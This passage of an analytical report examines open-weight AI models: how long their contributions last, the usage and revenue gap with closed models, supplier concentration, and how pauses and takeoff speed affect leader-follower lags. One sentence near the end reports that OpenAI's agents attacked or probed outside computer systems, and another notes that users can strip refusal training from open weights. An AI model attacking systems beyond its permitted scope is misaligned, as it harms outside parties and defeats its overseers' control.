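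| Users | They can switch quickly, including to a closed model |

Interest in any single model fades fast. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) studied 1.1 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had attracted any comments or proposed changes, and activity on a model lasted about six weeks on average. People were moving from one model to the next while the website as a whole grew, with almost nine times as many comments in the last three months of the study as in the first three. Comments are an imperfect measure of use, though, since a model that works well may need little discussion.

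Fine-tuned variants are numerous and mostly tied to their base models. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. A hospital that has fine-tuned one Qwen model on its records cannot transfer the changes to a new one with a different design, although it can reuse the records. Sometimes the variants keep people using an old base model. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that, among models uploaded in the year to August 2025, the second most downloaded was a new copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Users had built large libraries of artistic styles for Stable Diffusion, which probably explains much of its continued popularity.

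Serving software lasts longer. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary computers. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) examined the 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers had accepted by March 2026. By then the software could run 104 families of models on 17 kinds of hardware. A typical model family had needed only five changes, compared with 40 for a typical kind of hardware, so most of the work done for earlier models also served later ones.

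In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Datasets, evaluation tools and serving software kept members working together as they moved between models. But newcomers faced a steep learning curve, partly because the software was fragmented.

Training data is one of the most durable products of open development, but developers are becoming less willing to publish it. Most companies now release their models' weights, which become outdated quickly, and withhold the data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79% of downloads up to 2022 and about 40% in 2025. Mozilla's September 2026 report counted 16 notable open releases, and according to Tom's Hardware, none included the information about training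 data that the formal definition of open source requires.

### Why weights do not improve the way Linux did

Supporters of open AI often point to Linux, the free operating system that Linus Torvalds first released in 1991. It took Linux 26 years to run on all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers, which it did in 2017. It also runs most web servers and, through Android, most smartphones, but more than 30 years has not been enough for it to displace Windows on desktop computers.

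Linux improved because many programmers could each fix a small fault by changing a few lines of code. Others could read and test the change, and the fix stayed in later versions. Choksi and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for model weights. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like code, so contributors cannot easily see what to correct. Improving a large model throughout usually requires expensive retraining, and its developer would rather use that computing power for a new model. Outsiders therefore mostly correct the documentation. One exception was Geneformer, a model for analysing gene activity, whose users contributed substantial technical changes.

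Moving to a new model is also often easy. Moving a company's software to another operating system can take months or years, which gives people a reason to keep improving the one they have. Choksi and colleagues compare the switching between models to an open-source project whose contributors abandon it for a rival version every 50 days.

People who adapt an open model still help to improve it, but indirectly. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) describes how a model's owner can learn from outside developers' applications and fine-tuning, then use the lessons in its next model. The owner can keep that next model closed, whereas everyone receives the improved version of Linux. The comparison with Linux therefore fits software such as llama.cpp better than models such as Llama or Qwen.

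### A simple model of the open stock

Whether these products build up depends on how fast people add to them and how fast they go out of date. Suppose *S* is the stock of useful open work at the start of a year. Then

*S* next year = *S* + *c* + *rS* − *dS*

Here *c* is the new work people would contribute anyway, *r* is the extra work the existing stock makes possible, as a share of that stock, and *d* is the share of the stock that goes out of date. For example, llama.cpp's existing code makes it easier to support another model, which adds to *r*, while a new chip that needs different code adds to *d*.

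The stock compounds only if *r* is greater than *d*. If *r* is smaller, the stock levels off at *c* / (*d* − *r*), because losses grow until they equal the additions. The table starts with no stock and adds 10 units of new work a year.

| Case | *r* | *d* | Stock after 3 years | Stock after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 10% | 40% | 22 | 33 |
| Grows by the same amount each year | 20% | 20% | 30 | 150 |
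| Compounds | 30% | 10% | 36 | 720 |

In the first case the stock reaches two-thirds of its final size in three years, so the next twelve years add only 11 units. In the last case those twelve years add 684 units. But after three years the two stocks are still fairly close, at 22 and 36 units, and llama.cpp is less than four years old. Open language models therefore have too short a record to show directly which case applies.

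Nobody has measured *r* or *d*, but *d* is clearly high for weights. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads only during a model's first year, partly because better or more efficient models usually appear well within that time. If open weights lost 90% of their value each year, *r* would have to exceed 90% for the stock to compound. For serving software, datasets and skills, *d* is probably much lower, so a modest *r* might be enough.

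The growth in the number of models on Hugging Face looks like compounding. The first million took over 1,000 days from March 2022, and the second million took 335, according to AI World (2025). However, the count includes models that have become useless, and about half of all those counted have fewer than 200 downloads. The acceleration could also come from a rising *c*, as more people and money entered AI for other reasons. If so, growth would slow when the money stopped, even if the existing stock remained as useful as before.

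Downloads are much more concentrated than uploads. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face attributes the same percentage to only 200 models. This appears to be a mistake, since the researchers combined the top 200 models from each week into one list.

Some new work comes from the existing stock. The American start-up Thinking Machines built the model options in its Tinker product entirely on open weights, and later released an open-weight model of its own, Inkling-Small. But a larger stock needs more upkeep. Individual contributors made about 65% of the accepted changes to llama.cpp in its earliest months and about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. Gerganov's company employed the core team until February 2026, when the team joined Hugging Face to secure long-term support. If employers stopped paying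 for such work, *r* would fall and *d* would rise.

### What became of the "no moat" forecast

In May 2023, a Google engineer's memo leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Meta's first LLaMA models had recently come out, and outside developers had quickly adapted them to many purposes. Zemlin (2025), in *We Have No Moat*, quotes the engineer's warning that open-source developers were "lapping us". In Zemlin's summary, the engineer wanted Google to work with these developers instead of concentrating on the next giant model.

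The forecast was partly right. Prices for a given level of ability fell sharply, as one would expect when sellers have little protection from competition. According to Business Standard, Mozilla found that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4's fell from about $20 per million tokens three years ago to about $0.40 in mid-2026. The report attributes much of the fall to Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models, which forced other companies to cut their prices in 2024.

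But Google and OpenAI, along with Anthropic, still lead at the end of 2026 and have continued to spend heavily on giant models. The engineer seems to have been right about how easily others could reproduce existing abilities but to have underestimated how much leaders could gain by developing new ones.

Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, went further in February 2025, claiming that the leaders' advantage had shrunk to 24 hours. His main example was Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Hugging Face released an open version a day later, though Zemlin acknowledged that it was not yet comparable. The open version also consisted of instructions and tools around a language model, which are much quicker to reproduce than the model itself. DeepSeek's R1 model, released weeks earlier, had trailed the leaders by about four months on general tests.

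Zemlin also cites Stanford researchers who turned an open model into a reasoning model with 1,000 worked examples, 26 minutes of training and about $30. He notes that the base model cost far more. This supports a narrower claim, that open developers can build on a strong base model extremely quickly once somebody has paid for it.

### More use than revenue

The best public evidence on how much open and closed models are used comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. In their data, closed models processed 80% of the tokens and earned over 95% of the revenue, even though they cost about six times as much as open ones.

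Nagle and Yue then looked for customers using a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on standard tests. They estimated that switching them all to the open models would have saved $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, or roughly 70% of spending. Other methods gave estimates of $20 billion to $48 billion.

These figures probably overstate the waste. Nagle and Yue compare only prices and test scores, and open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Customers may also want reliable service, legal assurances or a supplier they already know. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that such reasons may explain customers' choices, and that they cannot separate these reasons with their data. Still, if the savings are anywhere near this large, open models could gain many users over the years without improving.

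Open models' share of use has already risen. They processed nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts their share at 69% in mid-2026. But token counts overstate their popularity, because a coding agent can use an enormous number of tokens on one task. In Mozilla's July report, American companies with closed models still led by number of requests, with Google alone receiving 29%.

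Open models earned only about 4% of OpenRouter's revenue between May and September 2025. This is what one would expect from a fifth of the tokens at a sixth of the price:

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6) = 4%

Mozilla pairs the same 4% with "roughly a third" of use, but open models reached a third only later in the year. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, a 69% share of tokens would bring open models about 27% of revenue. Their developers would not receive all of that money, because any company can host the weights and charge for access. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that maintainers of widely used models may lack the resources to sustain them. Low prices help customers immediately but leave developers less money to spend on the next generation of models.

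Many companies also struggle to get open models into finished products. In May 2026 SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. More of them used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but only 51% of open-model users ran them in finished products, compared with 63% of closed-model users. Large companies were much more likely than small ones to reach that stage with closed models (73% vs. 54%), but only slightly more likely with open ones (57% vs. 53%). Mozilla says this is because large companies can buy support for closed models, while the market for open-model support is less mature.

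Projects with an established technology supplier reached finished products 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those that companies built entirely themselves. Time could therefore help open models. As more suppliers learn to support them, success rates should rise, and most of what the suppliers learn would carry over to the next model. But leading developers can improve their own products too. Independent developers' software for controlling one laboratory's model once beat the laboratory's own software by almost 22 percentage points on a coding test. Within two months, the laboratory adapted its software to its newest model and overtook the independent developers.

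Hardware also limits who can run the best open models. The mean size of models downloaded from Hugging Face grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users with powerful machines account for most of the increase in the mean. The best open models, such as Kimi K3, need dozens of expensive chips, while Inkling-Small fits on a single data-centre chip. Cheaper hardware will let more people run today's large models, but by then the best open models may be even larger.

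### Leaders use the open stock too

A growing stock of open work narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. Nagle and Yue point out that AI developers rely on open software at every stage, including PyTorch for training models and vLLM for serving them. Closed laboratories can use this software and read any published method, usually without having to publish anything in return.

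Free software that saves a fixed amount helps poorer developers more. A tool that saves $5 million a year is worth 5% of one developer's $100 million budget but only 0.05% of another's $10 billion budget. But a method that makes every training run 20% more efficient doesn't change the ratio between the two developers' effective compute.

The earlier formula for the lag, *L* = ln *R* / ln *G*, shows how much this matters. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute (*R* = 10) is about 10 months behind if effective compute grows 15-fold a year for both (*G* = 15). The last three rows assume that the open stock multiplies only the follower's effective compute.

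| Effect of the open stock | *R* | *G* | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | 10 months |
| Speeds up both developers | 10 | 20 | 9 months |
| Doubles the follower's effective compute once | 5 | 15 | 7 months |
| Doubles it every five years, after 5 years | 5 | 15 | 7 months |
| Doubles it every five years, after 15 years | 1.25 | 15 | 1 month |

Extra years close the gap only in the last case, where the stock keeps growing and leaders cannot use the part that helps followers. Little open work seems to fit this description, because leaders can download almost anything that followers can. The most likely candidates are tools for conditions that leaders don't face. For instance, llama.cpp has received about 130 changes for Huawei's chips, which matter far more to Chinese developers than to OpenAI. But llama.cpp runs models and does not train them, so these changes mainly help people use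 existing models.

Hardware companies also benefit. The part of llama.cpp that has received the most work, with about 800 accepted changes, runs models on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's engineers made a minority of those changes, and the leading individual contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads then wrote short pieces of code that let their chips use much of the same work, which helped them compete with Nvidia.

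Nvidia has become more active in the code for Vulkan, a standard that works on different manufacturers' chips. By 2026 Nvidia was making about half the changes to that code, and at least one important addition worked only on Nvidia hardware. Lee, Li and Widder see a risk that companies will steer shared software towards their own products.

### A few companies supply the best weights

Thousands of people can improve serving software, but only a few companies can afford to train open models near the frontier, and any of them can stop publishing. Meta is the clearest example. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2023 that it released Llama mainly to win market share and build a community of developers around Meta. In April 2026 it kept Muse Spark closed. Anyone with a copy of Llama can still use it, but the Llama models are ageing. The serving software llama.cpp began as a way to run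 Meta's models but now supports many others, so it no longer depends on Meta.

Alibaba has partly retreated too, by releasing Qwen4-Max without committing to publish the weights. Its decisions affect many people because Qwen has more derived models than Google's and Meta's models combined. If Alibaba stopped publishing its best models, developers could still adapt the old ones, but those developers would fall further behind each year or have to start again with another model family.

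Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits to a company of publishing a model's weights cover less than half the immediate costs. They infer that companies expect to gain later, by learning from outside developers and attracting more users to future models. The evidence for these later gains is indirect, because Jamison and Yu assume that companies choose the most profitable level of openness, then attribute whatever short-run benefits cannot explain to long-run ones. Government support or a wish for publicity could explain some of this openness instead.

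Chinese companies may have further reasons to release open models. Mozilla links their releases to an industrial policy of making developers around the world dependent on Chinese models. Chinese companies also need fewer scarce chips to serve users who run the models on their own hardware. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suspects that state support plays a part, but notes that it is hard to separate from private investment. He adds that if Chinese developers rely on distillation, closed laboratories are paying much of the cost of open models.

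The developers most likely to catch up may also be the most likely to stop releasing open models, which would reduce the supply of those models. Jamison and Yu cite Habibi (2025), who found that companies may have less incentive to publish a model's weights as its quality approaches the frontier. A company whose model is well behind Claude can win attention by giving it away, but if the model were better than Claude, the company could charge for it.

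New suppliers have so far replaced those that withdrew. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- or ninefold, and MiniMax moved from closed models to open ones. By June 2026, models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Tencent and MiniMax were among the five most used on OpenRouter, measured by tokens processed. Amazon and Thinking Machines have released American open-weight models. South Korea chose five companies to build competitive domestic models, and three of these models trended on Hugging Face at the same time in February.

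The stock model also applies to suppliers. Suppose six companies publish weights near the frontier and each has a 15% chance of stopping in any year. With no newcomers, fewer than four would remain on average after three years, and probably none or one after fifteen. With one newcomer a year, the number would stay at about six or seven indefinitely. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the rate of entry matters more over a long timeline than any one company's decision to leave. Entry becomes less likely if only companies with large revenues can afford to develop frontier models.

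### The dispute over open weights

Governments could also change the supply of open models, and they disagree about whether open weights make a country safer. Developers cannot recall weights once they have published them, and users can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended supporting open models while gathering evidence that might justify restrictions later.

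A US export-control order gave supporters of open weights a new argument in June 2026. It made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for about 20 days, and customers who relied on them could do nothing. A company running downloaded weights on its own machines would have been unaffected. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies behind its hospitals and power grids. However, European governments that stop depending on American companies could end up depending on Chinese ones for new models.

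In the United States, the dispute centres on China. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the allegation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In its report, Mozilla called the claim "asserted, and unshown". The US government's November limits on rented computing power leave existing model weights available but could delay new ones.

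A ban on using Chinese weights would affect American businesses more directly. At the start of December, a company that had to switch from Kimi K3.1 Pro to the best American alternative, Amazon's Ergo, would have lost nearly three months of AI progress, while its competitors abroad could have kept using Kimi.

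## What an earlier or later arrival changes

If advanced AI takes a long time to arrive, some of today's suppliers of open weights will probably stop publishing them and others will take their place. The leading developers could change too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might be able to do all AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

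### Who might lead in 2027, 2035 and 2045

If advanced AI arrives in 2027, Forethought expects one of today's leading American companies to develop it first. If it arrives in 2035, the leader will probably still be American, but it could be a different company or a government project. China would also have a substantial chance, especially if it could make its own advanced chips. If it arrives in 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

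Two contributors put numbers on these judgements, but the numbers are guesses, and Forethought presents the work as a rough research note. One gives the United States a 95% chance of winning the race if it ends in 2027, 80% if it ends in 2035 and 50% if it ends in 2045. The other puts China's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 10%, 30% and 50% for the same dates.

Today's leading developers could lose their place if current methods stopped producing better models and investors lost patience before anyone found new methods. Governments might start projects of their own. Forethought also expects a late takeoff to depend more on chip manufacturing, and thinks China might expand its industrial production faster than the United States.

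A change of leader might not help small developers. If China led in 2045, DeepSeek or Moonshot might have caught up, but Mistral would still be behind, just behind different companies.

Forecasters disagree about which date is realistic. *How to pace the US frontier* reports forecasts from the AI Futures Project, some of whose members wrote *AI 2027*. Members' median estimates for AI that fully automates software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, on a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century.

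### How late followers would arrive

The table shows when a follower would reach fully automated AI research if its lag was four months at the end of 2026. The rates of change are assumptions.

| Leader arrives | Lag stays the same | Lag shrinks by 10% a year | Lag grows by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 4 months (April 2028) | 3.6 months (April 2028) | 4.4 months (May 2028) |
| End of 2035 | 4 months (April 2036) | 1.5 months (February 2036) | 9.4 months (October 2036) |
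| End of 2045 | 4 months (April 2046) | 16 days (January 2046) | 24 months (January 2048) |

Whether the lag is shrinking or growing changes the follower's arrival date by less than a month if advanced AI arrives in 2027, but by two years if it arrives in 2045.

Measurements since 2022 aren't precise enough to show which column is right. A 10% change in a four-month lag is only 12 days, while estimates of today's lag differ by months depending on the method. The lag could therefore be changing fast enough to determine who is competitive in 2045 without the change being detectable yet.

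The lag also becomes harder to believe as it shrinks. Training alone took 56 days for Olmo 3, so followers could get within 16 days of the leader only by making the same discoveries independently, and some of them would then probably make discoveries first.

### How a fast takeoff turns months into a large gap

Suppose a leader and a follower both gain 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 a month, and the follower is four months behind, a gap of 5 points. The leader then automates its research and progresses ten times faster, at 12.5 points a month. The follower continues at the old pace until it reaches the same level of automation four months later.

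Over those four months the gap grows by 11.25 points a month, from 5 points to 50. The leader's four-month lead is now worth 40 months of progress at the old pace. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 126 in 2023 and the best public models of late 2026 score about 174, a difference of 48 points. (The ECI may not be reliable for models so far beyond today's, so the numbers only illustrate the scale.)

Once the follower speeds up too, the gap stays at 50 points.

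Earlier access to automation would make a large difference. If the follower could use the leader's automated researchers after one month, and use them equally well, the gap would stop growing at about 16 points, a lag of less than six weeks at the new pace. If the leader's progress only doubled in speed, the gap would reach just 10 points even after the full four-month wait.

Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if AI arrives later, for two reasons. First, an early takeoff is likely to run mainly on AI improving its own software. AI will probably automate that work first, and it can have an effect faster than designing better chips or expanding chip production. Second, if each improvement is hard to achieve, AI will take longer to reach the threshold and will improve more slowly afterwards.

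Both reasons are plausible, but some causes of a late arrival would have the opposite effect. If governments agreed to stop training frontier models for several years while factories kept making chips, the end of the agreement could set off a very fast takeoff, as the AI Futures Project warns.

Progress would probably speed up gradually rather than jump tenfold overnight. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with a capability scale that runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's main example, the leader covers the scale in 18 months, taking about 15 months for the first half and three for the second.

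By Gan's formulas, a follower six months behind on the same path would have covered only 29% of the scale when the leader finished an 18-month takeoff, and 40% if the takeoff lasted 36 months. Doubling the length of the takeoff helps the follower only this much because so much of the progress still comes at the end.

Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period are between 9 and 18 months. One of its forecasters gives a 10% chance that it takes longer than 3.6 years, and another gives a 10% chance that it takes longer than 15.5 years.

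### Why the reason for a long wait matters

Advanced AI might arrive late because it is harder to build than people expected. In that case, if progress continued at today's pace, the extra years alone would not change the lag.

If growth in effective compute slowed equally for everyone, the lag would get longer, as the formula ln *R* / ln *G* implies, and so would the wait for advanced AI, by the same factor. Suppose the goal requires 1,000 times today's effective compute:

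| Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait for advanced AI | Lag with a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| 4.5-fold | 4.6 years | 18 months |

If a slowdown of this kind alone delayed arrival from the end of 2027 to the end of 2045, the wait would be 19 times as long, and a proportional increase would stretch a four-month lag to more than six years. The real lag would probably grow much less, because a follower can distil a model or rebuild a method in months however slowly the frontier moves.

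A slowdown could also affect followers more than leaders. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the shared progress small developers rely on would slow if leaders kept more discoveries to themselves. As long as shared progress didn't stop, small developers would still eventually catch up on measures with a ceiling.

Followers gain most if the leaders hit a technical limit first, because followers can keep improving until they hit it too. After that, the lead depends on who finds a way past the limit. Leaders can test more ideas because they have more computing power, but they also have more to lose from a long stall. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, and a collapse in their revenue or valuations could leave them unable to pay. Small developers might survive on less money, although many depend on the same investors.

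A deliberate pause by the leaders helps followers in a similar way, but it usually has an end date. Followers gain at most the length of the pause, and less if some leaders carry on. If everybody pauses, the gap in capability between the leader's and follower's models stays the same, but the calendar lag grows, which can be misleading. A follower that was six months behind at the start of a one-year pause would be 18 months behind at the end, because the leader reached the follower's level 18 months earlier.

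### How long a leader can stop and stay ahead

A leader that stops training can stay ahead for longer than its calendar lead. The follower has been improving partly by copying the leader, and the closer it gets, the less there is left to copy. Gan represents this with an equation for how much the follower improves each month:

change in *B* = *a* × e^(γ*t*) × φ(*B*) / φ(0) + δ × (*F* − *B*)

*F* is the leader's capability and *B* is the follower's. The first part is the follower's own research, which starts at speed *a* and grows at rate γ as the follower gets more computing power. The φ terms make research more productive as the follower's AI improves, up to ten times at the top of the scale.

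The second part is diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Each month it closes a fraction δ of the gap. Gan's main example sets δ at 10.6%, so diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first. Diffusion falls to zero if the follower catches up.

If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, a halted leader would stay ahead for this many months:

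catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A follower that copied nothing would catch up after exactly its calendar lag. A follower that got 80% of its progress from diffusion would have a *u* of about 4 and need twice as long.

The last part of the gap is the slowest to close. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, the follower would close about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31% in the next six. But during a short pause, it would gain nearly as much time as the leader lost. In a six-week pause, for example, it would close about 23% of the gap.

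Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than deriving it from data. The project judged that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted American frontier. Gan then worked out how much diffusion would make both true. A different balance between copying and independent research gives quite different results. The table shows his catch-up times, in months, for followers that start six months behind. The last two columns apply when both sides have paused and the follower then secretly resumes.

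| Share of progress from diffusion | Speed of own research, relative to leader's | Catch-up from the start | After a 12-month joint pause | After a 24-month joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The follower in the top row does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. Many real followers have more computing power than that. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would do its own research at nearly a third of the leader's speed. Interpolating between the second and third rows gives a catch-up time of between eight and nine months for such a developer.

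Catch-up times shorten during a joint pause because both sides keep accumulating chips. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that breaks the agreement after two years can close it much faster than one that breaks it on the first day.

Gan uses this result to ask how long a voluntary agreement between two countries could last. Each country must gain enough from the pause to cover the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to deter cheating, and this takes more monitoring as the catch-up time shrinks. In his main example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months.

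These durations depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. The length of the takeoff has almost no effect on the result. Doubling it to 36 months raises the limit from 18.9 to 19.1 months.

The model can also be used to roughly compare the restrictions that governments and leaders are now imposing on followers. Halving diffusion, which represents better protection of methods, adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time. Two other changes represent chip restrictions. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. These cuts are not equally difficult to achieve, so the comparison can't show which policy gives the most delay for the effort.

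A follower that catches up with a paused leader may still not reach advanced AI first. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower secretly keeps working during a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader. The follower then has no one to copy and its own research is slow, so the leader still reaches the top of the scale first after resuming work, in month 39.6. A follower with more computing power would have a better chance of staying ahead.

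### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, a small test of whether followers gain when leaders slow down. The table lists the main pauses by the date the companies announced or reported them.

| Developer | Date | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
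| OpenAI | 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards |
| Anthropic | 30 November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
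| Anthropic | 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI's pauses came after its agents attacked or probed outside computer systems. The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

Anthropic's November delay, by contrast, was meant to give the company time to improve security and make the model behave as intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no security incident had prompted it, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company moved more than 100 employees from developing capabilities to working on security and the model's behavior, and it introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model for research on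 the next one.

The lag of the best open-weight model at release fell during this period, from 95 days for Kimi K3 in July to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, but the pauses probably explain little of this. The leading model that K3.1 Pro matched had come out on 1 September, so only the August pauses could have delayed it, and by a few weeks at most. The lag had also changed by a month or more between earlier open models, when no leading developer had paused.

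The later pauses will affect the measured lag only when a follower matches a model that those pauses delayed. No open model had matched one by early December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model.

Other leaders also kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If one leader pauses while another improves, followers gain on the company that paused but not on the frontier. The autumn's tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation would tend to lengthen followers' lag, which could hide any benefit they got from the pauses.

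The pauses may also have been too small to matter much. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that postponing a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Even a one-week effect would be undetectable, because measurements of the lag disagree by months.

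By Lifland's estimates, restrictions on using AI for research would have more effect than postponing one training run. If Anthropic applied its 14-day waiting period throughout a takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

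### Amodei's "extra year or two"

In September, Amodei (2026) made the general case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that today's models are good enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them about how AI goes wrong, so extra time would be more useful now than in 2023. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. He proposed slowing progress rather than halting it, and thought coordination could achieve this without the United States losing its lead.

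One objection to a slowdown is that followers would use the time to catch up. President Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei also takes this danger seriously. His conditions, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, include keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China and preventing model theft and unauthorised distillation. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks leading American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

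With a lead of that size, the American companies could not expect to stay ahead if they halted for two years. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down without China could gain about a year at most. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

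A leader can gain more time by slowing down than by stopping. In Gan's model, a leader never loses its lead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. Under his main assumptions, the leader could cut the share of its computing power used to improve capabilities from 50% to about 0.85%. The takeoff would then last 47 months instead of 18, and the follower would catch up just as the leader finished. That would add 29 months, which is more than Amodei's two extra years.

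But the extreme slowdown would use up the leader's entire lead, and most of the remaining danger would come from the follower. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader races alone, and his model gives 80% if the follower races too. The extreme slowdown lowers the 80% only to 72%, because the follower does less safety research and reaches dangerous capabilities at about the same time as the leader. The leader would also have less room to slow down if the follower had more computing power than Gan assumes.

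However, followers might also slow down. China could decide to do so because it faces the risks too. Even if it did not, its developers would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to adopt.

The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from government spies. If they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing down to improve their security could therefore give them a longer lead when it mattered most.

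Cooperation among the leaders would be fragile because each could gain by cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an agreement among companies to develop AI at a fraction *g* of full speed, where rivals need a time *L* to notice a violation. The cheater gains a lasting lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). If the companies had agreed to half speed and detection took six months, the cheater would gain three months of full-speed progress. Amodei and the AI Futures Project both support placing outside evaluators inside each company, which could shorten the time to detection.

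If the rules applied only to the largest companies, small developers could continue at full speed and close some of the gap. But Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, fears that the leading companies would write rules that keep new competitors out. A small developer that had used the extra years to reach the frontier might then have to meet safety requirements designed for companies with many times its budget.
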